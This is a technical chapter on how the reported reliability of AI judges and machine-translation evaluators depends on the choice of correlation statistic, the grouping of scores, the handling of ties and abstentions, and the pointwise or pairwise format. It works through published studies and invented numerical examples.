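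### Five names for one number on binary data

For yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's τ-b (a version of τ that adjusts for ties), phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, provided both the judge and the humans use both labels, so it doesn't matter which one is used. Rao and Callison-Burch set out this classical result.

1. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The covariance of the two sets of verdicts is then (TP × TN − FP × FN) / N², and the variances are (TP + FN)(TN + FP) / N² and (TP + FP)(TN + FN) / N². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the earlier formula for phi, or the Matthews coefficient.
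2. Spearman replaces the scores with ranks. All the 0s share one average rank and all the 1s share another, so ranking only shifts and stretches the two values. Pearson ignores such changes, so Spearman equals Pearson.
3. Each concordant pair combines a true positive with a true negative, which makes TP × TN such pairs. Each discordant pair combines a false positive with a false negative, which makes FP × FN. Kendall's τ-b divides the difference by the square root of the number of pairs with different human labels, (TP + FN)(TN + FP), times the number with different judge verdicts, (TP + FP)(TN + FN). This is phi again.

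The earlier table of 100 items, for example, has 40 × 30 = 1,200 concordant pairs and 10 × 20 = 200 discordant pairs. Its τ-b is 0.408, the same as its phi.

The Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, phi and Matthews coefficients are equal on binary verdicts, so a paper that reports the first three as 0.41 has only one piece of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting at most one of the five, preferably as phi or Matthews, because those names indicate that the data are binary.

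The identity fails once there is a third level. With scores of 0, ½ and 1, ranking keeps the levels evenly spaced only if there are as many 0s as 1s, so Spearman and Pearson generally differ. On continuous scores, the coefficients measure different things, so reporting more than one can be informative.

### Which outputs to compare

A correlation also depends on which scores go into it. If several models answer the same prompts, a researcher can calculate it in three ways:

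- **Pooled:** one correlation over all the responses.
- **Within prompts:** a correlation over the responses to each prompt, then the average over prompts.
- **Within systems:** a correlation over the responses of each model, then the average over models.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 automatic evaluators using different combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. No two combinations gave the same ranking on a standard set of summaries, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did. Some papers don't state which grouping they used.

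The reason grouping matters so much is that some prompts are easier than others. In this invented example, four models answer three prompts, and each cell contains the human score followed by the judge's score:

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Medium | 5, 6 | 6, 8 | 7, 5 | 8, 7 |
| Easy | 9, 10 | 10, 12 | 11, 9 | 12, 11 |

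The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.90 and the correlation within each system is 1, but the correlation within every prompt is 0. The judge's scores reflect which prompts people found easy, but not which response to a prompt is better. If a team used the judge to select responses, it would always choose model 2, the second worst of the four. The judge's average scores for the models also have a correlation of 0 with the human averages.

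Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in a real judge. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The pooled correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27. The response GPT-5 scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Choosing by its scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

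Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

0.47 = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19),

where r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages. The last term, which is the only part that helps to choose a response, contributes just 0.06. These figures also imply that giving all four responses GPT-5's average score for the prompt would have raised the pooled correlation slightly, to about 0.48, even though the scores would then be useless for choosing.

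The low figure within prompts doesn't show that GPT-5 is a poor judge in general. All four responses came from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions, so many of the differences must have been small. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier pipeline and did not reconstruct them from human votes, so the study is better evidence about the statistics than about agreement with people.

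### Evaluators that can't see what they are grading

Pooling can also reward an evaluator for relying on the wrong cues. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator that marks down any translation containing many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, its scores will correlate with human scores across sentences, although names don't make a translation bad. The cue doesn't help to compare translations of the same sentence, because they should all contain the same names.

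To find out how much this matters, they built "sentinels", evaluators without the information they would need to do the job properly. They trained one to predict human scores from the source sentence alone, without seeing the translation. Another saw only a reference translation by a human, and the third saw only the translation to be graded. They then entered the sentinels in the 2023 evaluation contest of the Conference on Machine Translation. These are the Pearson correlations for translations from Chinese into English:

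| Evaluator | Pooled | Within sentences | Within systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.610 |
| Sentinel: translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| Sentinel: source only | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Sentinel: reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.345 |

(XCOMET-Ensemble and COMET are models trained on human scores. GEMBA-MQM is an AI judge in the usual sense, GPT-4 with grading instructions.)

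An evaluator that never sees the translation beats GPT-4 under both pooling and grouping by system, which should not happen. When scores are grouped by sentence, that evaluator gets 0 because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and GEMBA-MQM moves from seventh place in the pooled ranking to joint first. The contest's organizers pooled the scores that year, so evaluators that had learned which sentences are hard had an advantage on the official statistic.

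Perrella and colleagues suspect that the top evaluators had learned the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, though people rated many of these as perfect or nearly so. This evidence is only suggestive, because XCOMET and the sentinels are similar models trained on largely the same data, which would make their scores alike anyway.

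The problem persisted in the following year's data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that the source-only sentinel ranked 13th of 26 evaluators on pooled Pearson for English-to-German translations, ahead of established measures such as BERTScore. It tied for last when agreement was measured only among translations of the same sentence.

### Is the pooled correlation ever right?

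The best evidence for pooling comes from Gao and colleagues. They tested how reliably each statistic ranks evaluators, using 30 data sets and 32 evaluators, 18 of which were GPT models with different prompts and settings. They randomly split the inputs of each data set in half 1,000 times and checked whether the evaluators ranked in the same order on both halves. Pooled Pearson gave the most consistent rankings and was best at finding statistically significant differences between evaluators. Across groupings, Pearson did better than Spearman, and Spearman did better than Kendall.

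But consistency only shows that a statistic measures something precisely. The source-only sentinel would probably do well on pooled Pearson in both halves of a data set, because hard sentences are hard in both. A consistent pooled Pearson therefore doesn't show whether a judge can pick the better response.

Pooling is appropriate when the judge has to compare responses to different prompts. For example, a company that sends the worst 5% of its chatbot's answers to human reviewers has only one answer per prompt, so the judge needs to recognize that some prompts produce bad answers. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by sentence doesn't test whether an evaluator can recognize quality in absolute terms. Landesberg thinks pooled figures can also be appropriate for benchmarking models over many prompts, but if every model answers the same prompts, the difficulty of the prompts cancels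 out of the comparison. In the invented example, the pooled correlation was 0.90 even though the judge's ranking of the models was worthless.

Correlations within prompts have a different weakness because each is calculated from very few scores. DiIanni and Deutsch point out that if all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, its score becomes an extreme outlier. Human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1 have the same correlation with a judge's scores as 0, 0, 0, 0 and −25, so a trivial error counts as much as a severe one.

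They solve this by taking the difference in score between every two translations of the same sentence, pooling the differences from all sentences, and calculating one Pearson correlation on them. Large differences then count for more, and the difficulty of the sentence cancels out. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this equals Landesberg's correlation after subtracting the prompt averages. The source-only and reference-only sentinels score 0, and the translation-only sentinel falls to 16th place, compared with 6th to 11th on the other statistics tested.

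DiIanni and Deutsch also tested what the new statistic rewards. For each type of translation error, they created an artificial evaluator that detects every error of that type and no others. They compared these evaluators' results on the new statistic and on a rank-based accuracy that gives credit for correct ties:

| Correlation of an evaluator's result with | Differences | Rank-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
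| Average seriousness of its errors | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Number of its errors | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The rank-based accuracy mainly rewards finding frequent errors, because a minor error can reverse the order of two translations as easily as a major one. That is a fault if users mind a few large errors more than many small ones. The new statistic is more vulnerable to a single extreme score, so researchers should check for extreme scores before using it.

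### Binary verdicts have the same problem

The difficulty of prompts can also inflate kappa and Youden's J. Suppose 50 of 100 responses to provocative prompts are violations, and 10 of 100 responses to ordinary prompts are. A judge that flags every response to a provocative prompt and no others, without reading the responses, has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 64%. Its J is 0.48, about the same as judge B's on the Meta data, and its kappa is 0.40.

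If several models answered these prompts, the judge would give each one a violation rate of 50%, however safe it was. A team can check for this by giving the judge the prompts without the responses. If J hardly falls, most of the judge's apparent skill comes from recognizing dangerous prompts.

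## Whether ties and abstentions count as errors

It isn't obvious whether a judge has made a mistake when it prefers one of two responses that people call equally good, calls a tie where people have a preference, or declines to give a verdict. Researchers drop such cases, count them as errors, or give the judge credit when people also called a tie, and this choice alone can move a judge from first place to fifteenth.

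The argument for dropping human ties is that a tie often means only that the difference was too small to matter, so a judge shouldn't be penalized for picking a side. Zheng and colleagues excluded ties from their 85% figure, Norman and colleagues followed their example, and the organizers of the translation contest ignored human ties from 2010 to 2020.

The organizers were stricter about ties from the evaluator. In seven of those years, they penalized an evaluator as much for giving two translations the same score as for ranking them in the wrong order. This is reasonable if the evaluator's job is to choose between the two, because a tie doesn't help anyone choose.

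Deutsch and colleagues want evaluators to get credit for a tie when the human scores are also tied. In recent contests, the human scores have come from expert translators who mark individual errors. Deutsch and colleagues trust these scores more than the earlier ones from crowd workers. If an expert finds no errors in either of two translations, the translations are probably about equally good, and a good evaluator should recognize that.

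### Kendall's τ with ties

Their example has six responses:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Judge K gives the four worst responses the same score, as people do, but swaps the best two. Judge L correctly orders every pair that people scored differently, but it also ranks the four responses that people scored the same.

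Six responses make 15 pairs, and this total is P. As before, C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. T_h is the number of pairs that only people tied, T_j the number that only the judge tied, and T_b the number that both tied. K has C = 8, D = 1 and T_b = 6, while L has C = 9 and T_h = 6. All the other counts are 0.

| Statistic | Formula | Used in the contest | Judge K | Judge L |
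|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | (C − D) / P | – | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j)) | 2021–2022 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ-c | 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1) / k) | – | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 2010 version | (C − D − T_j) / (C + D + T_j) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2014 version | (C − D) / (C + D + T_j) | 2014–2016 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
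| Accuracy with ties | (C + T_b) / P | 2023–2025 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

(In τ-c, n is the number of responses and k is the number of distinct scores used by the people or by the judge, whichever is smaller. Deutsch and colleagues print the formula without the factor of 2, which halves both values. A perfect ranking without ties would then score only 0.5.)

The 2010, 2013 and 2014 versions give L a perfect score, the same as a judge that reproduced the human scores exactly. K and L have nearly the same τ-b. K scores clearly higher only on accuracy with ties, because that statistic allows three possible answers for each pair (the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal). K gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and L gets six.

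Which judge is better depends on how the scores are used, though Deutsch and colleagues assume it is K. In an application that shows users the response with the highest score, L picks the best response and K picks the second best. L's ranking of the four worst responses does no harm in that case, but it does if a team treats every difference in score as a real difference, for example by reporting that response 4 improves on response 1.

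### Ties in the 2022 translation contest

Ties matter because they are common. In the 2022 English-to-German data, when people scored two translations of the same sentence, they gave both the same score 53% of the time. In most of these ties, neither translation contained an error. The share of ties was 42% for Chinese to English and 44% for English to Russian, and Deutsch and colleagues expect it to grow as translations improve.

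The evaluators' tie rates varied much more. COMET-22, a model that outputs decimal scores, tied only 1.3% of the English-to-German pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a quality score, tied 69.6% because its scores came from a small set of values. Other AI judges that grade on a short scale will also tend to produce many ties.

When Deutsch and colleagues ranked 17 evaluators and a dummy that ties every pair, the order depended heavily on the statistic (ranks in brackets):

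| Evaluator | τ-b | 2010 version | Accuracy with ties | The same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
| Dummy | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

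(MaTESe marks errors in a translation and adds up their severity, so it also ties often. Metric-X outputs decimals.)

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first under τ-b, fifteenth under the 2010 version and sixth under calibrated accuracy. The fifteenth place is the easiest to dismiss, because the 2010 version is a poor guide to the quality of a judge that often ties. Under that version a tie can only lower an evaluator's score, so replacing ties with coin flips raises it. When Deutsch and colleagues did this with MaTESe, the random noise raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15.

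### Undefined correlations

GEMBA-GPT-4's first place is also doubtful. The contest calculated τ-b separately for each sentence and averaged the results. If an evaluator gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ-b, like phi, is undefined, and in practice the sentence drops out of the average. An evaluator that gives all translations of each difficult sentence the same score is therefore graded only on the easier sentences.

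MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296 and MaTESe scored 0.281, which reverses their order in the table.

Deutsch and colleagues also showed that a contestant could exploit this. They sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins, so that translations with similar scores became ties. Its average τ-b rose substantially because many sentences dropped out of the average, even though the binned scores contained less information. They don't claim that anyone did this in the contest. Pearson and Spearman have the same weakness, since they are also undefined when all the scores are equal.

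If organizers counted an undefined correlation as 0, they would penalize an evaluator for calling all the translations equal even when people had done the same. Accuracy with ties avoids this problem because it is always defined, so every sentence stays in the average.

### Tie calibration

Accuracy with ties is unfair in a different way to evaluators that give decimal scores. Metric-X almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so it gets nearly every human tie wrong. Before calibration, its accuracy was 0.325, well below the dummy's 0.534.

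Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. Their algorithm, tie calibration, works like this:

1. List the difference between the evaluator's two scores for every pair.
2. Try each of these differences as ε, starting with the smallest. As ε grows, more pairs become ties. The evaluator gains a point for each new tie that people also tied and loses one for each pair it had in the right order.
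3. Keep the ε that gives the highest accuracy.

Judge L gets 9 of 15 pairs correct with no threshold, 10 with ε = 1 or 2, 9 with ε = 3, 7 with ε = 4 and 6 with ε = 5. Its calibrated accuracy is therefore 10/15, or 0.67. Judge K's best threshold is 0, so its accuracy stays at 0.93.

The threshold may not carry over to new data. For BLEURT-20, another evaluator with decimal scores, Deutsch and colleagues chose the threshold on the 2021 contest and applied it to 2022, then did the reverse. For English to German, this changed the accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese to English, the best threshold in 2021 was close to 0, and neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data. They suspect the cause was that people had tied only 23% of the pairs in 2021, compared with 41% in 2022.

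The contest avoids this problem by choosing ε on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues argue that this is fair because every evaluator is treated the same way. It is fair for a contest, but the resulting calibrated accuracy shows how well an evaluator could do with the ideal threshold for that data set. A team that plans to use a threshold should choose it on one part of its validation set and measure accuracy on the rest.

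A tie threshold also doesn't sort responses into consistent groups. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and ε = 1, the second is tied with both the first and the third, but the first and third are not tied with each other.

### Problems with calibrated accuracy

An evaluator's calibrated accuracy can't fall below the share of pairs that people tied, because a large enough ε makes the evaluator tie every pair and so match people whenever they tied. In the English-to-German data, that share was 53.4%, and Metric-X, the best evaluator, scored only 7 points higher.

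The floor hides differences among weak evaluators. REUSE, which tended to rank translations backwards (its τ-b was −0.074), had the same calibrated accuracy as the dummy. The 2024 results reported by DiIanni and Deutsch show the same effect. For English to German, an evaluator that gives all translations of a sentence the same score would get 0.429, which is the floor. BLEU and chrF, two older measures that count shared words or characters, both got 0.431, although their correlations with human scores were 0.15 and 0.19 on DiIanni and Deutsch's statistic of score differences.

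Accuracy with ties has the same problem as raw agreement when one class is common, and here the common class is "tie". A paper that reports accuracy with ties should therefore also report the share of human ties. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also calculating precision and recall separately for ties and for correctly ordered pairs. When they did this for COMET-22, they found that at almost any threshold it was much better at recognizing ties than at choosing the better translation.

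DiIanni and Deutsch, one of whom had helped to propose accuracy with ties two years earlier, object that it ignores the size of score differences. In one test, they compared human raters with automatic evaluators. Experts had scored the 2023 English-to-German translations three times, so the second and third rounds could be ranked alongside the automatic evaluators by how well they predicted the first. The two human rounds came fifth and eighth on accuracy with ties, but first and second on the correlation of score differences. If people are still the better raters, the ranking by accuracy with ties is wrong. That assumption was reasonable for 2023, but it gets weaker as evaluators improve.

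Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the contest's organizers still used accuracy with tie calibration for single translations. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how statistically certain each difference between two systems is.

AI judges ranked highest at scoring whole systems but did poorly on single translations. The top three groups for single translations were led by chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare a translation with a human one and are not trained on human scores. On the same statistic in 2024, these three ranked between 17th and 22nd of 26 for English to German. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis. The 2025 contest covered more languages, had harder texts and mostly used a different rating method,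 so several things besides the statistic could explain the result. Until someone separates these explanations, the result is weak evidence that AI judges are worse than word-matching measures at grading single translations.

### Pairwise verdicts with and without ties

Ties also make a large difference for judges that choose between two responses. In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, counting "tie" as a third verdict lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to the sixties. The agreement expected from random guessing also drops, from 50% with two verdicts to 33% with three.

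A win required the same preference in both orders, so the 85% also leaves out comparisons where GPT-4's preference changed with the order. It measures how often GPT-4 agrees with people when it gives a consistent preference, which is higher than its agreement rate across all pairs where people had a preference.

Dropping human ties is safer than dropping the judge's ties. If a team leaves out only the pairs that people tied, every judge is still scored on the same pairs. If it also leaves out pairs that the judge tied, each judge's answers partly determine which pairs it is scored on, as with undefined correlations. A team that drops human ties can still count the judge's ties on the remaining pairs as errors, or as half right if it would settle them with a coin flip.

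### Why kappa looks so low on MT-Bench

Ties also seem to explain why exact match on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa for all 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement and warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48.

Chance correction can't produce a gap of that size on its own. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced between A, B and tie, which would make expected agreement about 1/3. An exact match of 0.85 would then correspond to a kappa of

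(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78.

A kappa of 0.48 would require an expected agreement of 0.71. If the judge and the humans use the labels in the same proportions, expected agreement is lowest when all the labels are equally common. Norman and colleagues incorrectly write that balanced labels raise it.

A more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. Exact match leaves out the human ties, as the paper states. Kappa seems to include them, though the paper doesn't say so. Suppose people call 20% of the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B. A judge that never calls a tie, and picks the right response in 85% of the other comparisons, is right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the total. Expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so

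κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

More generally, if a is the exact match without human ties and t is the share of human ties, a judge that never ties and picks A and B equally often has

κ = (2a − 1)(1 − t) / (1 + t).

Norman and colleagues don't report t, but we can estimate it roughly from their results. With t = 22%, the formula comes close to the published kappa for several judges. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which provides another check. Alpha is lower than kappa when the judge and the humans use the labels in different proportions, as they must if only the humans call ties.

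| Judge | Exact match | Kappa, predicted | Kappa, published | Alpha, predicted | Alpha, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 0.395 | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.376 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.446 | 0.511 | 0.429 | 0.506 |

(The predictions are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper.)

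The first three judges' scores are almost exactly what they would be if those judges never called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa is higher than predicted and nearly equal to its alpha, as expected if it called some ties and often got them right. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, kappa and alpha are identical to three decimals for every judge.

JudgeBench has no human ties either, so kappa should be close to 2a − 1 if the correct answer appears equally often in each position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the formula gives 0.634 and the published kappa is 0.633. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives 0.928, but the published kappa is only 0.841. If exact match also leaves out the judge's own ties, Gemini calling a tie on about 5% of the items would be enough to produce this difference.

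None of this proves how Norman and colleagues calculated kappa. They plan to release the individual verdicts, which would settle the question. But if the reconstruction is right, their headline comparison mixes two different tests:

| For a judge with 85% exact match and no ties of its own | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human ties left out | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Human ties included (22%) | 0.66 | 0.45 |

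The published gap is the 40-point difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table. Chance correction accounts for 15 of those points with ties excluded and about 22 with ties included. The rest comes from including the ties, a large group of comparisons that the judge always gets wrong.

How ties are counted also affects how judges rank. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth of the 21 on exact match but 13th on kappa, probably because it hardly ever calls a tie. A team that needs a judge to pick winners has no reason to penalize it for that. A chance-corrected coefficient is still worth reporting, but it should cover the same comparisons as the raw agreement.

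### Abstentions

A tie is a verdict about two responses, while an abstention is the absence of a verdict. But teams have the same options for handling it, and Rao and Callison-Burch show that each one answers a different question. In their example, a human and a judge each decide whether 100 responses meet a criterion, and either of them can answer "cannot assess":

| Human verdict | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
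|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The same verdicts give three different results:

| Treatment of abstentions | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either side abstains | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Recode as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

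Dropping abstentions shows how well the judge and the human agree when both give a verdict. This figure equals their agreement on all responses only if abstention is unrelated to how hard a response is to grade. That is unlikely, since a judge usually abstains when evidence is missing.

Recoding abstentions as "not met" shows how well raters agree on which responses have demonstrably met the criterion. It suits a grading scheme that gives no credit without evidence. But a judge that abstains then gets the same score as one that confidently says "not met". Recoding also makes the model being graded look worse when the criterion is desirable, such as citing a source, and better when it is harmful, such as giving dangerous instructions. A safety team could therefore miss violations that the judge was unable to assess.

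Keeping "cannot assess" as a third class shows whether the judge recognizes the responses that people can't assess. But ordinary kappa treats a confusion between "met" and "cannot assess" as just as serious as one between "met" and "not met". Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to state a penalty for each kind of confusion. In this table, halving the penalty for confusions with "cannot assess" barely changes kappa, from 0.370 to 0.368.

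The treatment of abstentions can reverse the choice between two judges. In this invented example, people give a verdict on all 100 responses, and half of the responses meet the criterion. One judge always answers and is right 80 times. The other abstains on 40 responses, 20 that meet the criterion and 20 that don't, and is right on 54 of the remaining 60. Each judge's errors are split evenly between the two groups. The three kappas are also close to each other in this example.

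| | Always answers | Abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, abstentions dropped | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Kappa, recoded as "not met" | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Kappa, third class | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of responses on which the judge gives a verdict. If people will grade the responses without a verdict, the choice is between 20 errors with no extra work and 6 errors with 40 responses to grade by hand. Coverage and accuracy on the covered responses show this trade-off, while none of the kappas in the table do. This is why research on models that can abstain usually reports the two together.

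An agreement figure that drops abstentions is hard to interpret unless coverage is also reported. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, the judge and the human both graded 70 of 100 responses and agreed on 50. If both had been forced to grade the other 30, their overall agreement could have been anywhere from 50%, if they agreed on none of them, to 80%, if they agreed on all. With only 5 responses missing, the range would be 5 points wide. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore warn against comparing a kappa of 0.7 from a sample with 40% abstentions to the same kappa from one with 5%.

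When people can abstain too, researchers should directly count the responses that both the judge and the human graded. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the share of such responses as the product of the two answering rates, which would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, in their example. That is correct only if the judge and the human abstain independently. Here both abstained on the same 10 responses, more than twice as many as independence would predict, so the true share is 70%.

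The abstention rate is also worth tracking after validation. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, a change in the rate is often the first visible sign that a judge's prompt is unstable or that the responses the judge grades have changed.

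## How pointwise and pairwise formats change the reported reliability

A judge can grade responses one at a time (the pointwise format) or choose between two (the pairwise format). Papers report both kinds of results as agreement with people, but the same judge can score far higher in one format than in the other. Part of the difference comes from how agreement is calculated, and would appear even if the judge's assessment of every response stayed the same. The rest arises because a judge's choice between two responses doesn't always match the scores it gives them separately.

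### From six scores to fifteen pairs

In this invented example, a person and a judge each score six responses from 1 to 5:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The judge matches the human score on three of the six responses, so exact agreement is 50%. The squared errors average 1.0, compared with 3.33 for random scores with the same frequencies. Weighted kappa with squared penalties is therefore 1 − 1/3.33, or 0.70.

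We can convert the scores into pairwise verdicts by comparing every two responses and calling the one with the higher score the winner. Of the 15 pairs, the judge and the person put 11 in the same order and one (responses 4 and 5) in opposite orders. Of the remaining three, the judge alone ties two and the person alone ties one.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on scores | 3/6 | 0.50 |
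| Weighted kappa | 1 − 1/3.33 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all ties dropped | 11/12 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise accuracy, human ties dropped, judge's ties half right | 12/14 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise accuracy, tie as a third verdict | 11/15 | 0.73 |

The judge only gave scores and made no comparisons, so the rise in agreement from 50% to 92% doesn't mean it is better at comparing than at scoring. Pairwise agreement does not penalize the judge's leniency (its average score is 3.7, against 3.0 for the person). Pairs are also easier to get right by luck, because a coin flip picks the right winner half the time, while random scores with these frequencies would match the human score only 22% of the time.

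The 15 pairs also provide less evidence than 15 separate comparisons would. Response 4, which the judge scored two points too high, is in three of the four disagreements. As with rubric criteria, researchers should therefore estimate the error by resampling whole responses.

### Balanced pairs and unbalanced scores

If a coin flip decides which response comes first, each position holds the better response half the time. Let π̂ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first response. Expected agreement is then ½ × π̂ + ½ × (1 − π̂), which is ½ whatever π̂ is. If a is the accuracy, then

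κ = (a − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2a − 1.

Pointwise labels keep whatever imbalance the material has, which can lower kappa a lot. The two judges of safety violations in the Meta example show how much. Suppose a team pairs each of the 83 violations with each of the 917 harmless responses and asks which of the two is the violation. Judge A's existing verdicts answer the question if it flagged exactly one of them. If a coin flip settles the other pairs, the accuracy is

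sensitivity × specificity + ½ × [sensitivity × (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) × specificity],

which simplifies to (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. This is balanced accuracy, so kappa on the pairs equals Youden's J.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on single responses | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kappa on single responses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Pairs the judge's verdicts leave tied | 32% | 44% | 100% |
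| Pairwise accuracy, coin flip for ties | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kappa on pairs | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties dropped | 0.95 | 0.94 | undefined |

Judge A's kappa rises from 0.38 to 0.61 and overtakes judge B's, although A's verdicts have not changed. This is why Collot and colleagues can accept plain accuracy for pairwise comparisons while rejecting it for single responses. Dropping the ties makes both judges look excellent only because it removes a third or more of the pairs.

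Pairwise labels are balanced only if they record the winner's position. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, measures how often AI judges agree on which model won. It notes that when one model wins most of the comparisons, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. Suppose model X gives the better response in 90% of pairs, and a judge is right 90% of the time whichever model is better. If the responses are shown in random order and labeled "first" and "second", kappa is 0.80. If the same verdicts are labeled "X" and "Y", kappa is 0.59.

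### Answer order

The RewardBench loading fault is an extreme case of unbalanced positions. According to Norman and colleagues, the benchmark's official script shuffles each pair, but the standard loader for generative judges puts every chosen response first. A judge is then right exactly when it picks the first response, so its raw agreement equals π̂, the rate at which it picks the first response. Expected agreement is also π̂ because every reference label is "first", so the numerator of kappa is 0 for every judge.

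Norman and colleagues predicted, before testing the newest judges, that kappa on RewardBench would be no higher than 0.05. After they randomized the order within each pair, it ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A kappa of 0 for every judge is a good reason to check the data before concluding that the judges are at fault.

Randomizing the response order balances the labels but doesn't remove a judge's preference for a position. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the test-retest reliability of 0.992, had the largest position bias of the 21 judges (0.192). When the researchers swapped the two responses, its verdict changed on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs.

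The flip rate of 18.9% and the position bias of 0.192 aren't quite consistent. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and 50%. A pair whose verdict stays the same when the order is swapped gives each position one win, so if the judge never ties, an 18.9% flip rate can move that share by at most 9.5 points. The published 0.192 looks more like the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, with nearly all the flips favouring the same position. The bias would then still be serious, but about half as large as 0.192 implies under their definition.

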